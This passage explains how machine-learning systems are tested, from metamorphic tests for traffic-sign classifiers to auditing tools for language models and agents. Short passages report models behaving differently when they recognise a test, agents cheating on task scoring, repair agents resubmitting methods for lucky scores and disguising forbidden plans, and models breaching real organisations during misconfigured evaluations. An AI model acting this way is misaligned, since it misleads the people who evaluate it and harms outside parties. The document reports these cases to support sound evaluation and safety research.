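Suppose a team compresses photographs to find failures, uses disagreement after compression to judge other photographs, and then retrains the model on compressed images. Its scores will probably improve, but the improvement may be misleading. The figures in this example are invented:

| Measure | Before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed photographs that the model misreads | 12% | 2% |
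| Ordinary photographs that the compression oracle flags | 9% | 1% |
| Foggy photographs that the model misreads | 20% | 19% |
| Misread foggy photographs that the oracle flags | 50% | 10% |

After retraining, compression causes far fewer errors, but fog still causes almost as many as before. The oracle now misses most of the fog errors because the retrained model gives the same answer before and after compression, even when that answer is wrong. The fall in flags therefore overstates the improvement.

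This loss of detection is likely but not certain. In Bahat and colleagues' experiments, mirroring still exposed errors in networks trained on mirrored images. A team can check for the loss by remeasuring the oracle's detection rate on known errors after every repair.

The retraining experiment by Vekariya and colleagues was circular in one respect. It used the same transformations to generate both the training failures and the held-out failures, though not to judge the results, so much of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of change.

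Reusing photographs can have a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, retraining improved accuracy on held-out failures by 84 points when the fuzzer used nearly all the starting photographs, but by only about 24 points when it used a tenth. The larger and more varied training set may explain much of the difference. Familiarity with the photographs may also explain some of it, because two runs that each use 99% of the photographs must share at least 98% of them, while two runs that each use a tenth may share none.

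The team can prevent most of this by giving each transformation a single purpose before the first search: finding failures for retraining, judging unlabelled photographs, or measuring the final result. Transformations that do the same kind of damage are given the same purpose. Blur, compression and reduction in size all remove fine detail, so training on blur and then testing on compression would not be a fair test of generalisation. The photographs also need to be divided by purpose, with all pictures of one physical sign in the same group.

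### A plan for the traffic-sign classifier

A small team could divide the work like this:

| Job | Transformations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Find failures and retrain | Blur, compression, reduction in size | 1,000 labelled seeds |
| Judge unlabelled photographs | Small shifts and rotations | 5,000 from the road |
| Measure the final result | Darkening, overexposure, noise | 2,000 labelled, not used before |

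Mirroring is not on the list, because it changes the meaning of some signs. The team then works through six steps:

1. Set the strengths. Show people 100 signs at each of five strengths for all eight transformations, mixed with unaltered signs. This takes about 11 hours at ten seconds per altered image. Drop any strength at which people make more mistakes than on the unaltered signs.
2. Find failures. Three changes at five strengths make 215 combinations, or 215,000 runs on 1,000 seeds. A small classifier can do this in minutes. For a slow model, measure the 90 single changes and pairs, predict the triples, and run a random 20 triples to check the predictions.
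3. Check the failures. Inspect a few from each seed and discard those that people cannot read.
4. Retrain two copies of the network, each with the original training data. One also gets the confirmed failures, and the other gets the same number of random variants made with the same three transformations.
5. Run both copies on the road photographs and on their shifted and rotated versions. Label the photographs that either copy flags, along with a random sample of the rest, to look for errors that the seeds did not reveal.
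6. Run the final test once, on both copies and the original network. Include the unaltered photographs, to check that ordinary accuracy has not fallen.

If the team changes the network because of the final result, it needs new photographs and new transformations for the next final test. If the copy trained on failures beats the other on blurred and compressed signs, but not on dark or noisy ones, the search has helped only with loss of detail. The team should next collect photographs taken at dusk.

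## Testing language models and agents

The testing loop for traffic signs also works for language models, but each step is harder when the inputs are text and the outputs are open-ended. A tester can limit a change to a photograph by capping how much each pixel's value changes, but adding just the word "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning. Checking answers is also harder, because a sign has one correct label while a question can have many correct answers in different words. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Agents are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line, so their mistakes during testing can also affect the world outside the test.

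### Relations for text

Metamorphic relations are well suited to testing language models because there is plenty of text but few labels. The paraphrase relation from the forecasting tests applies to almost any question, although rewording a question can change its meaning.

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question rarely changes which one is correct. The exception is when an option refers to others, such as "both A and B", because reordering can change what it means. Otherwise, if "Paris" moves from option A to option C, the model's answer should also move from A to C. A model that answers A both times may be choosing by position.

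How swapping names should affect a model's answer depends on the question. Swapping "Anna" and "Ben" throughout an arithmetic problem should not change the number in the answer, but swapping them in "Anna is Ben's mother" must reverse the family relation that the model reports.

### Separating sensitivity from noise

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of runs with either of two phrasings. If the tester runs each phrasing once, the two answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, even though the phrasing has no effect. A disagreement still proves that one answer was wrong, but it is weak evidence that the wording caused the error.

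Repeated runs can distinguish sensitivity to wording from chance variation in a model's answers. Suppose the model is right in 9 of 10 runs on the first phrasing and 7 of 10 on the second. If phrasing had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur 58% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. With 9 and 3 correct answers, the figure is about 2%, so the model is probably sensitive to the wording. A tester who applies a 2% cutoff to 1,000 questions should expect chance alone to flag up to 20 of them, and should run the flagged questions again.

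To save compute, a tester can run each phrasing once instead of running every question 20 times, then repeat only the pairs that disagree. This misses some questions that are sensitive to phrasing. If the model is right 90% of the time on one phrasing and 30% on the other, one answer from each will still agree 34% of the time.

### Half a million metamorphic tests

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. They built 36 of these into a tool, described further in *LLMORPH* (2026), and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, and named the relationship between two people or things in a text.

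The outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14% and Hermes 2 the highest at 21%. All three models are old by 2026 standards, so the results say more about the method than about current models. Rates varied widely between relations:

| Change to the input | Expected effect on the answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | Same | 10% |
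| Irrelevant sentence at the end | Same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Random characters replaced | Same | 23% |
| Words replaced by their opposites | Different | 27% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |
| Two entities swapped in a one-way relation | Reversed | 80% |

The first row is a baseline for interpreting the others. Sending the same input twice produced a "violation" 10% of the time, as often as changing the capitalisation did. This suggests that changing capitals had little effect of its own, though the comparison is rough because the mix of tasks differs between rows.

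Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing tests nine times, and 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs. They conclude that random variation is not a major concern, but the other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer, so a single violation is often hard to reproduce.

They also checked 967 violations by hand (another passage gives 937) and judged 62% to be real errors. They took up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so this figure does not estimate the share of real errors among all violations. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad change to the input. For example, the tool misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, but the test still required the same answer. Other false alarms occurred because the program that compared answers did not always treat two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as equivalent.

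Repeating a test filters out false alarms caused by noise, but not those caused by a bad change to the input. Of the latter, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of real errors. A tester who kept only the violations that recurred in every run would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of real errors.

The inputs came from labelled datasets, so the results also show whether a violation helps to identify wrong answers to the original questions. Dividing the published shares gives these violation rates:

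| Task | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 12% | 13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 18% | 21% |
| Sentiment | 27% | 28% |
| Relation between two entities | 31% | 34% |

In this study, violations were almost as common when the original answer was right as when it was wrong, so a violation was little evidence of whether the original answer was right. The tests were more useful for finding altered inputs that the model handles badly. In 11% of all tests, the model's original answer was right but the model violated the relation. Checking only the original answer against its label would have missed these failures.

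### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

One defensive transformation for prompts works much like randomised smoothing for images. The system makes several copies of a prompt, adds random typos to each or paraphrases it, runs the model on every copy, and returns the most common answer. A harmful effect that depends on the prompt's exact wording may disappear in most of the copies. A tester can also check consistency by counting how many of these answers differ from the answer to the original prompt.

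Five copies require five runs of the model, and the changes can reduce accuracy. In Cho and colleagues' tests, when the original answer was right, the relation failed for 22% of copies with random characters replaced and 14% of paraphrases, compared with 6% of unchanged copies. Some of these failures were false alarms, so the loss of accuracy is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

A majority vote over a model's answers to several altered copies of a question can recover some of the accuracy lost when questions are altered. Suppose the model answers 78% of altered copies of yes-or-no questions correctly. If every question has the same 78% chance on each copy and the errors are independent, a vote over five copies is right 93% of the time. If the model instead gets every copy right for 78% of questions and every copy wrong for the rest, the vote is right only 78% of the time. The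 tester can check which case is closer by looking at how the errors are spread over the questions.

Voting works best for short answers. Long responses are almost never identical, so the system has to sort them into groups before counting votes, such as those that fulfil a request and those that decline it. If another model does the sorting, its mistakes affect the vote.

The distance guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for images doesn't apply directly to prompts, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small numerical amounts. A guarantee that covers a few changed characters would not cover a paraphrase that changes most of them. Voting across altered copies of a prompt is therefore better used as an extra check than as evidence of security. As with images, a claim that voting stops attackers needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about the vote. To measure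 sensitivity to wording, the tester should compare the results from the altered copies with those from the same number of runs on the unchanged prompt.

### Models that audit other models

Metamorphic relations work less well for behaviour that emerges over a long conversation, such as deceiving a user. For this, testers increasingly use automated auditing, in which one model creates the situation, the model under test responds, and a third model grades the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that works as follows:

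1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, for example to find out whether the model endorses a bad idea when the user claims to be an expert.
2. The auditor, a language model, invents the details, including the user, the background instructions and the results of any tools.
3. The target, which is the model under test, responds. The auditor continues the conversation or returns to an earlier point and tries something else.
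4. The judge, another model, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

This method resembles fuzzing, except that one model, the auditor, writes the variants and another, the judge, serves as the oracle. Anthropic tested 14 target models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target.

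One experiment tested when models report wrongdoing by the organisation they are working for. In a control version, the company was doing nothing wrong. For example, it was releasing clean water into the ocean, and the documents said this was safe. The control works like a directional relation, since removing the wrongdoing should stop the reports. Models reported the company less often but still did so sometimes, which suggests that they were partly responding to how suspicious the story sounded.

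Petri looks for many kinds of behaviour, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one kind occurs. In four stages, a model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, plays the user and the tools in each one, and passes the transcript to a judge. The main result is the share of transcripts that the judge scores at least 7 out of 10.

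To test whether Bloom can detect a behaviour, the researchers instructed models to show ten different quirks. They hid those instructions from the models that played the user and judged the transcripts. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from their ordinary versions. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

Bloom's percentages, like a fuzzer's results, do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. They also depend on which model plays the user. For one quirk, an increasingly peppy tone, the average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user and by about six when other models did. A team comparing two targets should therefore use the same auditor and judge for both.

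### How far graders agree with people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 is roughly 0.75 to 0.93, so it is uncertain which of the two is the better judge. The researchers had also refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably favoured them.

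Even with a high rank correlation, a judge and a person may flag different transcripts. Suppose transcripts are flagged at a score of 7 or above, and the judge scores each one two points lower than the person does. Their rankings would match perfectly, but the judge would miss every transcript the person scored 7 or 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale. As with other oracles, when the behaviour is rare, even a small false alarm rate can make most flags false.

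Judges can also be inconsistent or biased. In preliminary tests of Petri, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other companies' models. Using judges from several developers makes such a bias easier to notice, but people should still label a sample of transcripts for each new behaviour.

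### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside it. Automated auditors give many clues that a conversation is a test. Anthropic found that an automated auditor's simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real users and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

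*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* measures an audit's realism by showing the target model an audit transcript and a real one, and asking which is real. If the target could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. The researchers had the target criticise each of the auditor's planned messages, and the auditor rewrote them. This tripled the rate at which three models mistook the audit for the real transcript, but the rate stayed below 50%. The targets also mentioned being in a test about half as often. Such mentions give only a lower bound on how often targets recognise a test, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

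In more realistic audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 but fell slightly for GPT-5.5, so a tester can't correct for test recognition by adding a fixed amount to every model's score. The method also takes much more computation. Using a similar amount for longer audits with more attempts uncovered more concerning behaviour in the two Claude models.

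According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the third version of Petri can test a model inside the actual software used to deploy it. Anthropic has handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now includes more than 170 seed instructions.

### Faulty tests and real damage

Even experts can write faulty oracles. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to repair real faults from 12 open-source software projects, and hidden tests check each repair. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI created the benchmark by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

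In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark). A typical flaw is a test that accepts only one of several correct repairs. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected problems that were difficult for o3, and a faulty test makes a problem look difficult. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

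Faulty tests, like faulty metamorphic pairs, matter more as models improve. A model that solves 80% of the 500 problems fails only 100, and faulty tests could account for most of those failures.

The scoring rules can matter more than the tests. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. More testing would not settle such a difference, because the two figures are based on different definitions of success. Testers of agents should write the rule for scoring cheating before the first run and also report the results under any reasonable alternative.

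Testing an agent can also do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Unlike an image classifier, an agent with a working network connection can reach other people's systems during a test. Real tools make a test more realistic, but they also let mistakes do more damage. Before the first run, the tester should check from inside the test environment that the agent cannot reach outside systems, and should be able to stop every run at once.

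### Automated repair

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failed test in ordinary software leads to a particular place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere in its billions of parameters. Developers can change the prompt or filter the outputs, but correcting the model itself usually requires more training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that correct the model.

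Researchers chose ten language model failures, including deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and used the resulting score to plan its next attempt. The agents could not see the benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Most of their methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs.

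Chen and colleagues calculated the score from three to five benchmarks. They measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps, the ordinary mean is 34% but the geometric mean is only 17%. A method therefore has to improve results on every benchmark to score well.

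The evaluation followed much of the earlier advice about testing a repair. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. From the leading methods, the researchers chose the one that did best on this benchmark and tested it with Petri audits, which the search had not used. It did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which supports using several kinds of test during repair.

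The comparison with people is less informative. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven failures for which people had proposed methods. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' scores was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result.

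The check for lost abilities could miss moderate damage. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. With 500 questions and scores near 60%, for example, each interval extends about 4 points either way, so a method that lowered the score by 8 points could pass. The check did not cover other abilities, such as programming.

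The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of these became a reported result. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. The monitor was itself a language model and may have missed some cheating.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri audits covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. It used only about 2,400 training examples. Because the search optimised the Petri score directly, this result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the first experiment's. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements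 would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Both experiments dealt with failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much research on making AI systems safe involves vaguer tasks whose results people cannot easily judge. Automated researchers could then produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. More computing power would not solve this, because the agents would be improving a score that does not reveal the error.
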